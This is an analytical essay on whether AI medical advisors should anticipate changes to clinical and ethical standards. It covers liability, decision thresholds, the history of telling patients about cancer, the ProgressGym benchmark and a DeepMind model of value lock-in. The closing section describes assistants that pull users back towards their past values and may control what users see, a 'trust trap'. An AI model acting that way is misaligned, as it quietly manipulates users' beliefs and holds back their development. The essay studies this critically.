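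### Who answers for an AI advisor's mistake

When a doctor uses an AI advisor, the doctor is still the person most likely to be held liable for its mistakes. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes traditional doctrine as placing liability on clinicians, and the share owed by developers and hospitals as unsettled. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an older article on the UK and Ireland, also found courts reluctant to hold developers liable.

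Contracts can reinforce this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. This may be changing, though. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

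In November 2026 the American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' group, called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when that product injures a patient. It says a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. An earlier brief from the Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

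This is a lobbying position that would move costs away from the group's own members, but one of its examples describes a real problem. An AI system may make a plausible recommendation from an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check what information it used. The doctor also can't easily catch advice based on an outdated guideline unless the system names the guideline and version it followed.

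Another proposal would make the AI company itself a healthcare provider. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, a policy group. The bill would let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients through AI, provisionally at first and fully once the AI performs at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

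A patient who consults a chatbot directly has no doctor to sue. Malpractice duties normally begin when a provider takes on a patient's care, and it is unclear whether a general-purpose chatbot ever does that. The patient might have to sue the developer for ordinary negligence or for selling a defective product. In an ordinary negligence case, Hand's rule applies without the deference that doctors receive, so a developer couldn't win just by showing that rival chatbots also repeated a guideline that had been replaced. If the chatbot had followed a guideline that nobody had adopted, the developer could cite neither a published standard nor a doctor's approval.

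## Deciding whether to advise ahead of the standard

An advisor that forecasts that a standard will change must still decide whether to change its advice because of the forecast. The strongest argument for doing so comes from the theory of rational belief. If a doctor knows that she will doubt a drug next year for good reasons, it seems odd for her to keep trusting it until then.

### The reflection principle

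The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this idea precise in 1984 as the reflection principle. It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

where Cr₀ is a person's credence today and Cr₁ is her credence at some later time. On the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to degree r now. If she doesn't know what she will later believe, today's credence should be the average of the possibilities, weighted by how likely each is. A doctor who thinks she is equally likely to end the year 90% or 50% confident in a drug should be 70% confident today.

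Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book, a set of bets that a person considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose a doctor is 40% confident that a drug works and certain that she will be 70% confident next month. Today she would accept 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the drug works, and next month she would buy it back for 70 cents, losing 30 cents whether or not the drug works. If she thought she had only a 50% chance of becoming 70% confident, but her confidence in the drug assuming she did was still 40%, a side bet could guarantee a loss of 15 cents.

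By this argument, an AI advisor should already doubt a drug if it expects a competent panel to conclude from sound evidence that the drug is useless. If the advisor waited for the panel to publish, it would be giving advice it expects to regret.

### Why a guideline can change predictably

Panels revise guidelines only at intervals, so anyone who follows the trials can see some revisions coming. By contrast, a coherent person can't expect her own confidence in a claim to rise on balance, because that expectation would be a reason to raise it now.

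Panels also tend to change a recommendation only when the evidence passes some threshold. Suppose a panel will recommend a new drug once it is 90% sure that the drug is better than the old one. It is 85% sure today, and trial results are due next year. A good result would make the panel 97% sure, and a bad one 25% sure. If the panel is coherent, the average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each result, must be 85%, so the chance of a good result is five in six (0.83 × 0.97 + 0.17 × 0.25 ≈ 0.85). The recommendation is therefore 83% likely to change, even though the panel's expected confidence next year equals its confidence today.

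An advisor with the same evidence should be 85% sure that the drug is better. Learning that the standard will probably change gives it no reason to be more confident. The reflection principle supports adopting the belief that the advisor expects to be justified in holding later, which is not the same as adopting the next version of the standard.

### When a foreseen belief is no reason to believe

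According to *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers consider the unqualified principle implausible because it has many convincing counterexamples. Briggs sorts them into six types. In David Christensen's example, a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take it tomorrow has no reason to believe today that she can fly. She would lose money on the same bets, but Briggs argues that this reveals only self-doubt, not incoherence. In a reply to critics, van Fraassen (1995) compares most of their examples to the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair him.

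A standard that changes for reasons unrelated to evidence, such as the federal vaccine schedule, is a similar case.

Forgetting is another exception. In William Talbott's example, a man eating spaghetti knows that he will later forget this dinner and, remembering only how often he eats spaghetti, put the chance that he had it tonight at 10%. He should still trust his senses now. Spohn's *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) treats van Fraassen's version as a principle about learning and adds a backward-looking one for forgetting. Similarly, a panel that writes a guideline for all patients with a condition leaves out facts about individuals. The next version won't mention that this patient has one kidney, so an advisor that knows this shouldn't ignore it to match the panel.

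The exception that matters most in medicine is misleading evidence. Patrick Maher imagined a magician, Persi, who can persuade anyone that he knows how a coin landed. You are 90% sure that he really does know. If he tells you it landed heads, you will become certain of heads, but the right credence is 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus a 5% chance that he guessed correctly. Briggs calls the gap the expected departure, D, and corrects the principle to

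Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

With Persi, D is 0.05. If an advisor has no idea whether a panel is more likely to overreact or underreact, the possible errors cancel, D is about zero, and the advisor can adopt the verdict it expects from the panel without adjusting it. But panels have sometimes given too much weight to a single striking trial, as they did with tight glucose control. Suppose an advisor expects such a trial to make a panel 90% sure of a treatment, and believes that trials of this kind make panels overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the panel does become 90% sure, the advisor should be 70% sure.

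It is harder to decide what to believe now when you expect evidence against your view. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs concludes that she should doubt the hypothesis now if she expects the new evidence to be true and not misleading, though many people feel she should stand by it until contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence isn't the same as having it. Briggs seems right, since the other scientists' record is evidence she already has. Similarly, a doctor who has just read a single-centre trial in intensive care should discount its result before anybody repeats the trial, because such results have rarely held up.

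Finally, people may change how they judge evidence. Briggs gives the example of a student who expects to become 90% confident that God exists if she enrols at an imaginary university where every professor thinks people may choose what to believe. Whether that prediction should affect what she believes now depends on whether she thinks the university would improve or damage her judgment. Likewise, if a panel is about to adopt a new method of grading studies, an advisor should follow the panel's future grades only as far as it has reason to think the new method is better.

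Briggs's Qualified Reflection covers all these cases. It applies only to people who are certain that they will respond rationally to true evidence, though people who are nearly certain should come close to following it.

### Knowing the verdict without the reasons

An advisor that predicts a panel's verdict doesn't yet have the panel's reasons, even when those reasons will be excellent. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) distinguishes deferring to someone's information from deferring to her judgment. If a weather forecaster has all the information you have and more, and she reasons well, you should adopt her probability of rain. But suppose she says 5% and doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru.

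An AI advisor can treat a panel the same way. When a trial comes out after the panel's literature search, the advisor can ask what the panel would conclude if it read the trial today. The advisor then uses the panel's judgment without having to forecast when the panel will next meet or how long it will take to agree on the wording.

Advising ahead of the standard requires some knowledge of how the panel that writes it reasons. Suppose a panel member tells a reporter that the next version will drop a drug, but not why. The panel may have seen new evidence of heart damage, in which case a patient may need to stop taking the drug now. Or it may have found the drug too expensive or wanted a shorter document, in which case nothing has changed for a patient who already takes the drug and does well. An AI advisor that knows only the decision has to weigh these explanations by how likely each one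 is. If it knows the reason was heart damage, it can check whether the damage occurred in people like this patient.

### The chance of a new standard and the chance of a better result

An advisor therefore needs to estimate separately how likely the standard is to change and how likely the new course is to be better for the person asking. The decision should depend on the second estimate, with the first used only as evidence about it.

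Suppose a guideline is 80% likely to change to recommend a new treatment. If it does, the treatment is 70% likely to be better for this patient. If it doesn't, probably because a trial disappoints, the treatment is 20% likely to be better for her. The treatment is therefore 60% likely to be better for her (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). If the panel were just as likely to change the guideline whether or not the treatment worked, the 70% and 20% would be equal, and the forecast would contain no information about the treatment.

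The patient's own circumstances can widen the gap between the two probabilities. Randomised trials report average effects for groups, but a patient needs to know whether her own expected benefit exceeds her expected harm (Marcucci, 2013). Sinclair, Cook and colleagues show how to calculate this. Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of strokes, and a patient would accept its side effects if doctors had to treat no more than 50 people like her to prevent one stroke. The drug is worth taking if her risk of a stroke without it is at least 1/(50 × 0.25), or 8%. A panel could correctly recommend the drug for people over 65 because most of them are above that level, but the drug would still be wrong for a 66-year-old with a risk of 3%.

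Patients also differ in how much they mind the harms of treatment compared with the disease, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds a weight for this. If this patient minded the side effects half as much, her minimum risk would fall to 4%. The advisor has to ask her how much she minds them, because a forecast of the guideline can't supply that weight.

### A rule for departing from the standard

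The decision can be put as a short calculation. Call the chance that the new course is better for this person p. If it is better, she gains g compared with the current standard, and if it is worse, she loses l. Departing from the standard also has a cost, c, whichever way things turn out. All three must be in the same unit, such as months of good health. The expected benefit of the new course is

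p × g − (1 − p) × l − c

The advisor should recommend the new course if this is above zero, which happens when

p > (l + c) / (g + l)

If g = 2, l = 3 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 3.5/5, or 0.70. For the patient whose guideline is 80% likely to change, p is only 0.6, so the new course has an expected value of 1.2 − 1.2 − 0.5 = −0.5. An advisor that mistakenly used 0.8 for p would calculate an expected value of 0.5 and wrongly recommend the new course.

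Without c, the rule is a standard one in medicine. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a threshold for treating a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic and colleagues write it as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit to people who have the disease and H is the net harm to those who don't. Replacing B with g and H with l gives l/(g + l). Sinclair and colleagues have already added costs to such a threshold, though theirs are economic.

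Here c represents the problems caused by departing from the current standard. A pharmacist may query the prescription, an insurer may refuse to pay, and a doctor may be harder to defend in court. In the example, c alone determines the decision, since the threshold would be exactly 0.60 without it. If c is as large as g, no level of confidence justifies departing, because doing so gains nothing even when the forecast is correct.

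Patients differ in how much they mind the possible harm, so the same evidence can justify different advice. For someone who minds it half as much, l is 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.57, so a p of 0.6 is just enough. For someone who minds it twice as much, the threshold rises to 0.81. The same answer to everyone who asks whether to follow the expected guideline will therefore be wrong for some of them, even if the forecast is perfect.

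Estimates of p also tend to be too high when they come from people who are excited about a treatment, such as a trial's lead investigators, and a model trained on their papers may overestimate p too. The formula can't correct for this bias. An advisor that estimates p at 0.72 when the threshold is 0.70 can't be confident that the true value is above the threshold, so it should keep to the standard or get better information.

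### The value of waiting

So far the choice has been between acting now and never acting, but often the person can also wait. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out two thresholds for the probability of disease when a doctor can order a test. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and test first in between. A trial that is about to report resembles such a test, except that the patient can't order it and has to wait for the results.

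Waiting is most valuable when the new course can't be undone. Suppose it is an operation, a trial will settle next year whether it is better, and a patient who waits can still have it then, by which time it will be the standard if it works. If it is better, waiting costs her w, the part of the benefit that she loses through the delay. If it is worse, waiting saves her from it. Comparing the two options, she should have the operation now only if

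p > (l + c) / (w + l)

This is the earlier rule with g replaced by w, so the decision now depends on how much of the gain from the operation she would lose by waiting, rather than on the whole gain.

| Loss from waiting (w) | Threshold for acting now |
| --- | --- |
| 2 (the whole benefit) | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |

The table uses the same l and c as before. At p = 0.8, operating now has an expected benefit of 0.5, so an advisor following the simple rule would recommend it. But if a year's delay reduces the benefit by only half a unit, waiting has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2, more than twice as much. Waiting is better on average, even for a patient who doesn't mind risk, because she can use the trial's result before she commits.

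Trials rarely settle a question so completely, and waiting is less valuable when the result is weaker or comes later. There may also be no trial, so an advisor should check whether anyone is collecting more evidence before telling a patient to wait for it.

Waiting doesn't always favour the current standard, since the standard treatment may be irreversible. For example, a guideline might recommend removing an organ with a small, slow-growing tumour while a trial tests whether regular scans are enough. A patient who starts with scans can still have the operation later. With p at 0.6, below the threshold of 0.70, the simple rule would keep her to the standard. But if a year of scans risks a loss of only 0.5, because she could switch to surgery when the trial reports, the threshold falls to 0.40 and the advisor should recommend scans. This calculation assumes that the tumour does grow slowly,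 and a mistake about that would be serious.

### How strong is the case for the current standard?

The usual arguments for following the current standard affect particular terms of the rule, and they are stronger in some situations than in others.

A standard **pools expertise**. Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and disagree about which horse won. Each should think the other just as likely to be right. Otherwise you could conclude that you were the better judge merely by disagreeing with your friend and assuming she was wrong. For the same reason, an AI advisor that reads the same trials as a panel and reaches the opposite conclusion should lower p. The argument is much weaker if the disagreement comes from a trial the panel hasn't read, because the panel's members have given no opinion on the new evidence and the advisor can defer only to their general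 way of reasoning.

Elga also thinks complete deference is rarely right. If a trusted forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants, you would conclude that something was wrong with her. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, similarly asks Claude to match its uncertainty to the evidence, even where this conflicts with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. But this concerns what Claude believes and reports. An advisor can tell a patient that it doubts a recommendation and still judge that p is below the threshold for departing from it.

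Other people can check advice against a published standard. This is valuable while models still misapply revisions they have been given, because a pharmacist who knows the guideline may catch the mistake. The pharmacist would find it much harder to catch a mistake in advice that deliberately departs from the guideline, because the departure looks the same whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. An advisor can make checking easier by naming the trials it relies on, but few patients could evaluate those trials.

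A standard also **coordinates** people who work together. Nurses, pharmacists and the night doctor on a hospital ward all expect the usual treatment, so they are more likely to make a mistake with a patient on a different plan. This raises c in a hospital, but coordination hardly matters to someone deciding at home whether to buy a blood pressure monitor.

The remaining argument for following the current standard is that someone should be answerable for the advice. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, a commentary on Anthropic's document, objects that Claude gets a professional's discretion without the accountability, since it has no licence to lose and no liability. This may overstate the lack of liability if courts are starting to hold companies responsible for their AI systems. But the objection favours the current standard when a patient consults a chatbot alone, because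 a named body at least stands behind the recommendation. It is weaker when a doctor has read the advisor's reasons and made the decision. Following the standard also doesn't protect a model that misquotes it, so a developer needs to answer for its model's mistakes under either policy.

### One mistake repeated to many people

An AI advisor can repeat a mistaken medical forecast to far more patients than a single doctor can. Anthropic's document describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices" and suggests imagining the same message sent by 1,000 different users. It also warns that errors can be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct. That warning is about an AI taking independent action, for example after discovering a fraud, but it applies equally well to medical forecasts.

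Suppose 10,000 patients ask about the same treatment, and any forecast has a 30% chance of being wrong. If each patient has a different doctor and the doctors' errors are independent, about 3,000 patients will get bad advice, and the number will almost never be far from that. If all 10,000 ask one model, there is a 70% chance that none of them gets bad advice and a 30% chance that they all do. The average is 3,000 either way. Scale by itself therefore doesn't make anticipating worse for the average patient. (Real doctors read the same journals and make some of the same mistakes, so the contrast is less sharp than this.)

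Still, there are good reasons to prefer the scattered errors. A hospital may cope with a few injured patients a week but not with thousands at once. When doctors disagree, they can also compare their patients' results to learn who was right, which is impossible if every patient gets the same treatment. And because some standards are only common practice, a very widely used model could cause the change it predicted. Its developer might then count the forecast as a success, even though the new treatment was no better than the old one.

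Outdated advice from an AI can spread just as widely as premature advice. A model that still uses the American Academy of Pediatrics' withdrawn guideline on urinary infections will repeat it to every parent who asks about them. Following a current standard can do similar harm once new evidence contradicts it, as happened with tight glucose control. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful answer as automatically safe.

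This reply shows that a model that keeps to the standard is still responsible for the errors it repeats, but it doesn't make the two policies equal. If the current standard is wrong, a model that repeats it fails to help patients, but most of them would have got the same bad advice from their own doctors. If a model departs from the standard and is wrong, it harms people who would otherwise have been better off. This defense doesn't cover stale advice, since an up-to-date doctor would have given something better.

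If a developer thinks the model may overestimate p by 0.1, it could add a margin to the threshold, requiring 0.80 where the formula gives 0.70. Other doctors' underestimates may offset one doctor's overestimates, but an error in the model's reading of a trial affects everyone it advises. A developer can correct a model in a day, whereas persuading doctors to use streptokinase took years. But the developer first has to find out that the advice was wrong, and it may never hear what happened to patients who asked a question once and didn't return.

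### Three decisions

The figures below are invented to show how the rule works in very different situations.

| Decision | Gain if better (g) | Loss if worse (l) | Cost of departing (c) | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency operation instead of drugs | 6 | 6 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Blood pressure checks at home | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Heavier electrical supply in a new building | 2.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

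**An urgent, irreversible treatment.** A patient arrives at hospital with a condition for which the guideline recommends drugs. Recent research favours an operation, but only within six hours, so waiting for more evidence has no value for this patient and the simple rule applies. If the research is one single-centre trial, the poor record of such trials puts p well below the threshold of 0.58, and following the current standard is better. If two large multi-centre trials have agreed, p might be 0.85, and the advisor should tell the doctor that the operation is probably better, even if the guideline panel won't meet for two years. At a hospital where the surgeons have rarely done the operation, c might be 3, which would raise the threshold to 0.75.

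**A cheap, reversible precaution.** A committee is considering whether people who take a certain medicine should check their blood pressure at home. A patient can buy a monitor now and stop using it if the committee decides against the idea, so even a 25% chance that the checks will help her is more than enough to justify recommending one. The main danger is that false alarms lead to extra appointments and unnecessary pills. If that happens often, l might be 0.6 instead of 0.1, and the threshold would be 0.44. An advisor that recommends the monitor to a million people has to count those consequences, since a small average loss then adds up to a great deal of unnecessary treatment.

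A developer is building a block of flats, and a future building code may require a heavier electrical supply. Fitting it now costs 1 unit. Fitting it in ten years would cost 6, because builders would have to open the walls. The present code allows the heavier supply, so the developer can satisfy both versions of the code and c is zero. Discounted at 5% a year, the later cost is 3.7 in today's terms, so the gain from acting early is 2.7.

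The heavier supply is worthwhile because the code requires it, whereas the drugs in the medical cases work equally well whatever the guidelines recommend. The chance that the code will change is therefore much closer to p here. A long horizon also makes a change more likely. If the chance is 5% a year, it reaches 40% over ten years, well above the 27% threshold, so anticipating the change is the better choice.

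Even so, the two probabilities can differ, because new codes often exempt existing buildings. If half the possible changes would do so, p is only 0.20, and the developer should build to the present code. Cheaper preparation may still be worthwhile. If empty ducts in the walls cost 0.1 and would halve the later bill, they save 0.37 on average at today's prices, nearly four times their cost.

A career decision is similar, except that everyone must at least meet the current standard. A student may expect her profession to require a longer degree in ten years, but she needs today's licence to start work, and new requirements often exempt people who are already licensed. She also can't get back the extra years of study if the forecast is wrong. Following the current standard is therefore the better choice unless the longer degree is worth having for other reasons. She can keep the longer degree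 open as an option by choosing a shorter course whose credits count towards it.

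## When the changing norm is an ethical one

The rule for departing from a standard depends on whether the new course is better for the person asking. For a drug, researchers may eventually find that out through a large trial. For an ethical norm, such as how much a doctor should tell a dying patient, they can find out what patients want and how they cope with the news, but they can't measure how much weight a patient's wish to know should have against her family's wish to protect her.

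The later version of an ethical norm is not necessarily better. Members of a profession may change their values because they have heard better arguments, but they may also be responding to lawsuits, politics or fashion.

### Telling patients that they have cancer

In 1961 Donald Oken surveyed 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago, and 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Even those who did tell often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy" (Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, *Communication*). In 1977 Novack, Plumer and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to the medical staff of a university hospital, and 97% of the 264 who replied preferred to tell the patient (*Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient*, 1979).

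The two groups of doctors worked in different places, and only 38% of the 699 doctors in the second survey replied. Even if every doctor who didn't reply was against telling, about 37% of the staff would still have favoured it, compared with at most 10% in Chicago. The choice of hospital alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

Both groups of doctors gave clinical experience as the main reason for their policy. Answers to Oken's other questions suggested that emotion and personal conviction mattered more, and he concluded that the doctors' reasons had no scientific basis. Novack and colleagues concluded the same about their own respondents, who were also less likely than the earlier group to say that research might change their minds. The doctors of 1977 therefore had no better evidence for the new norm than their predecessors had for the old one. The surveys show that the profession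 changed its mind, but any argument that it was right to do so needs other support.

*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* notes that the causes of the decline of medical paternalism are hard to pin down. Aljubran (2010), in *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, lists several: the Nuremberg trials had exposed experiments on people who never consented, movements for the rights of women and consumers encouraged patients to make demands too, and cancer treatment had improved. Better treatment is a change in the facts. It gave patients decisions that they couldn't make without knowing the diagnosis, so some doctors may have begun to disclose it without changing their values.

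The written rules on honesty with patients changed last. The American Medical Association's code of ethics contained nothing on the subject until 1980, according to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*.

### What an advisor could have said in 1961

If a doctor in 1961 could have asked an AI advisor whether to tell a woman she had breast cancer, an advisor following the standard of the time would have suggested keeping it from her. One trying to anticipate the next standard would have looked for a trend in the surveys that Tomori and colleagues and Aljubran describe.

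| Year | People surveyed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1948 | 1,244 American adults | 63% said a doctor should tell a person who has cancer |
| 1950 | 100 cancer patients and 100 other patients | 89% and 82% would want to know |
| 1953 | 442 Philadelphia doctors | 31% always told patients |
| 1955 | American public | 64% said a doctor should tell |
| 1957 | Patients at a Wisconsin tumour clinic and their families | 87% of those who answered said doctors should tell |
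| 1960 | 5,000 doctors | 16% always told patients |
| 1961 | 219 Chicago doctors | 90% generally did not tell |
| 1962 | American public | 60% said a doctor should tell |

The doctors answered differently worded questions, so their percentages aren't strictly comparable, but nothing in them suggests a move towards telling patients the diagnosis. Public opinion barely changed in 14 years. An advisor that extrapolated from these figures would have predicted that doctors would keep concealing the diagnosis, and it would have been wrong within two decades.

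The table does contain a good reason to tell the patient, but that reason is what patients want, not a trend. When researchers asked patients about themselves, more than 80% wanted to know. The public polls, which asked about "a person" with cancer, produced lower figures, perhaps because people want to protect others from news they would want to hear themselves. Time reported that when Otis Bowen, a general practitioner in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his patients what they would want for themselves, 96.5% said they would want to know.

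In January 1963, while most of the profession still disagreed, the Cleveland Clinic surgeon Hoerr argued for honesty with cancer patients in *Thoughts on What to Tell the Patient with Cancer*. He wrote that among about a thousand cancer patients, he knew of no suicide that resulted from telling a patient the diagnosis, though he might not have heard of every one. He described an industrialist whose wife had insisted that he not be told. The man learned his diagnosis when his own company's insurance form crossed his desk, and he asked Hoerr why he had lied. Hoerr also warned families that if a doctor would lie to the patient, they could never fully trust him when they fell ill themselves.

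These arguments didn't depend on what other doctors would think in 1977, and they didn't lead Hoerr to the later norm. He thought that always telling was as faulty a policy as never telling, and he was willing to withhold the diagnosis from patients he considered emotionally unstable. Although he was ahead of his profession on disclosure, he still shared some of its prejudices. He insisted on informing the head of a household, but if a patient was a mother of young children and her husband objected, he thought the doctor needn't volunteer anything, though he should answer her direct questions.

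A sound advisor in 1961 would have told the doctor that most colleagues concealed the diagnosis, that surveys suggested patients wanted to know, and that nobody had good evidence that telling them did harm. It would then have suggested asking the woman how much she wanted to know and giving her a truthful answer. Waiting for her to ask is less satisfactory, because she may not know there is anything to ask. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* questions the common intuition that misleading a patient by silence is more excusable than lying to her.

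### ProgressGym: learning from nine centuries of moral change

An AI trained on the medical opinions of 1961 would have repeated them to everyone who consulted it. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about today's models, which learn from current text and people's current preferences. These may include moral mistakes that nobody has noticed yet, and models that influence millions of users could entrench them, a result called value lock-in. Past societies corrected some of their mistakes, for example by abolishing slavery, so the paper proposes training AI to imitate the way human values have improved.

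To study this, they collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and divided it by century. They started with two sizes of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and trained a separate copy of each for every century, using that century's text. The resulting 18 models represent the people of nine centuries. They used a 5,104-question questionnaire to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers. The benchmark compares two models by the cosine similarity of these numbers, which is 1 when both sets are in the same proportions.

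An assistant in ProgressGym moves through history one century at a time and has three tasks:

- **PG-Follow:** learn each century's preferences and match them. A perfect score is 8.
- **PG-Predict:** learn from the same information, but come close to the values of later centuries. A perfect score is 45.
- **PG-Coevolve:** influence the human stand-in, which trains on the assistant's answers as well as on the next century's. The score, again out of 45, depends on how close the stand-in comes to later centuries.

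Following methods train the assistant only on the current century's preferences. Extrapolating methods first project each preference into the future, then train on the projection. Qiu and colleagues combined each type with two common training techniques. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a separate model to score answers, while DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the assistant directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For the first two tasks, which had two variants of each method, the table gives the better variant's score.

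| Method | Follow: RLHF / DPO | Predict: RLHF / DPO | Coevolve: RLHF / DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following only | 4.28 / 7.03 | 23.25 / 31.68 | 38.65 / 36.65 |
| First-order extrapolation | 6.24 / 6.95 | 27.16 / 31.33 | Failed / 36.54 |
| Second-order extrapolation | 6.75 / 6.68 | 29.49 / 30.07 | Failed / 38.96 |

Extrapolation has shown no clear advantage so far. A method that made no predictions scored highest on the prediction task. With RLHF, second-order extrapolation beat following on the first two tasks, but it still scored below every DPO result on prediction, and on the third task it broke the model's ability to follow instructions. With DPO, second-order extrapolation scored highest on the third task, though following with RLHF came within about 0.3 points. The researchers call these results exploratory, and they ran only the smaller models.

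The paper describes its extrapolating methods in two ways that don't match, so it is also unclear what they computed. Suppose the stand-in defended slavery in one century (scored −1) and rejected it in the next two (+1 each). According to the paper's theorem, second-order extrapolation fits a curve through those three points, which falls to −5 two centuries later, a strong defense of slavery. But the equation that defines the method gives a straight line that stays at +1. The same equation would make first-order extrapolation repeat the latest century's score rather than project a trend.

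### Are later values better, and whose values are they?

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. But PG-Predict and PG-Coevolve both award more points for resembling later centuries, so the scoring treats later values as better. An assistant with the 21st-century model's values would get full marks in every round of PG-Predict, even if it had learned nothing from the people it was advising. If the 22nd century turned out crueller than the 21st, an assistant would score higher for adopting the crueller values.

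The collected texts don't show a steady direction either. The researchers' measure of religion in the texts peaks in the 16th century and falls sharply after the 17th. A forecaster in the 1500s who extended the rise would have expected religion to become even more prominent. The benchmark moves in steps of a century, so it also wouldn't show the reversal on cancer diagnoses, which took 16 years.

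History is a fair source of examples for a benchmark that needs some measure of progress, because the last few centuries did bring real improvements, including the end of legal slavery in most of the world. But we recognise abolition as progress because of what slavery did to people, not because of when it was abolished, and the benchmark's scoring uses only the date.

The historical models are also weak substitutes for historical people. Each began as Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so even the 13th-century model had been trained on information about later centuries. When the researchers asked it how God and the King were related, part of its answer was that "in many monarchies" people often consider the king to be appointed by God, which is how a modern encyclopaedia would put it. Another language model had also altered its historical training text by cleaning the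 documents and translating old English into modern English. Nearly all the documents are in English, and they come from the minority of people whose writing survived.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models have limited ability to reflect historical trends. Models of different centuries gave similar answers to basic moral questions. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been stable, but the extra training may have done little to alter Llama 3's modern values. Either explanation would help methods that follow norms without anticipating change, because an assistant that matches one century would already be close to the next.

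The researchers also recognise that extrapolation can strengthen or weaken opinions already in the data but can't produce a moral idea that nobody has had. They suggest that AI might instead help with moral philosophy, which would mean looking for reasons as well as trends.

### How an assistant could hold its user back

An assistant can cause value lock-in without having strong opinions of its own. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) models an assistant that learns its user's values and slows the user's own development by reflecting those values back.

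The model represents values as positions in space. E is the position that currently works best in the user's society, V is the user's position, and M is the assistant's picture of the user. In the simplest version, E moves at a constant speed v. The assistant updates its picture at rate L:

dM/dt = L(V − M)

The user learns from the environment at rate w, while the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength a:

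dV/dt = a(M − V) + w(E − V)

Over time, all three settle into moving at speed v, with fixed gaps between them. Setting dM/dt equal to v gives V − M = v/L, so the assistant trails the user by v/L. Setting dV/dt equal to v and substituting that gap gives

v = −a(v/L) + w(E − V)

and therefore E − V = v(1 + a/L)/w. The paper's own derivation gives the same result, written as v(a + L)/(Lw). The table uses v = 0.01, L = 0.1 and w = 0.1.

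| Strength of the pull (a) | Assistant behind user | User behind environment | Assistant behind environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

A stronger pull triples the user's gap, but the assistant still agrees with her as closely as before, so she has no reason to distrust it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. An assistant that learns faster does less damage. If L were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the gap in the last row would be 0.2.

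The paper proves that, in this model, any increase in a makes people worse off. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the assistant can only pull the user back towards her past. A real assistant might also teach her something. If it told the doctor of 1961 about the surveys of patients, it would raise w, the rate at which he learns from the world. With a at 0.2, it would have to triple w to offset its pull towards the past. It might instead lower w by controlling what its user sees. In an extension where half of what the user learns about the world is actually the assistant's picture of her, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.7.

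### What the simulations add

The simulations follow 1,000 pairs of users and assistants with 60 dimensions of values, some shared by everyone and some local to a group. Users influence each other and change a little at random. As in the equations, a stronger pull left users further behind a moving environment. It also slowed their recovery when the environment jumped, especially where a was above 0.25 and L below 0.1.

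In one run, the environment jumped at step 30. Users with a weak pull (a = 0.1) soon recovered, while those with a strong one (0.5) stayed far behind and kept using their assistants. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the run lasted only 150 steps, and their stability proof implies that the group would eventually catch up. At the paper's default settings, the slowest-closing part of the gap halves in about 32 steps with the weak pull and 89 with the strong one. The delay is long but temporary, so "lock-in" is too strong a word.

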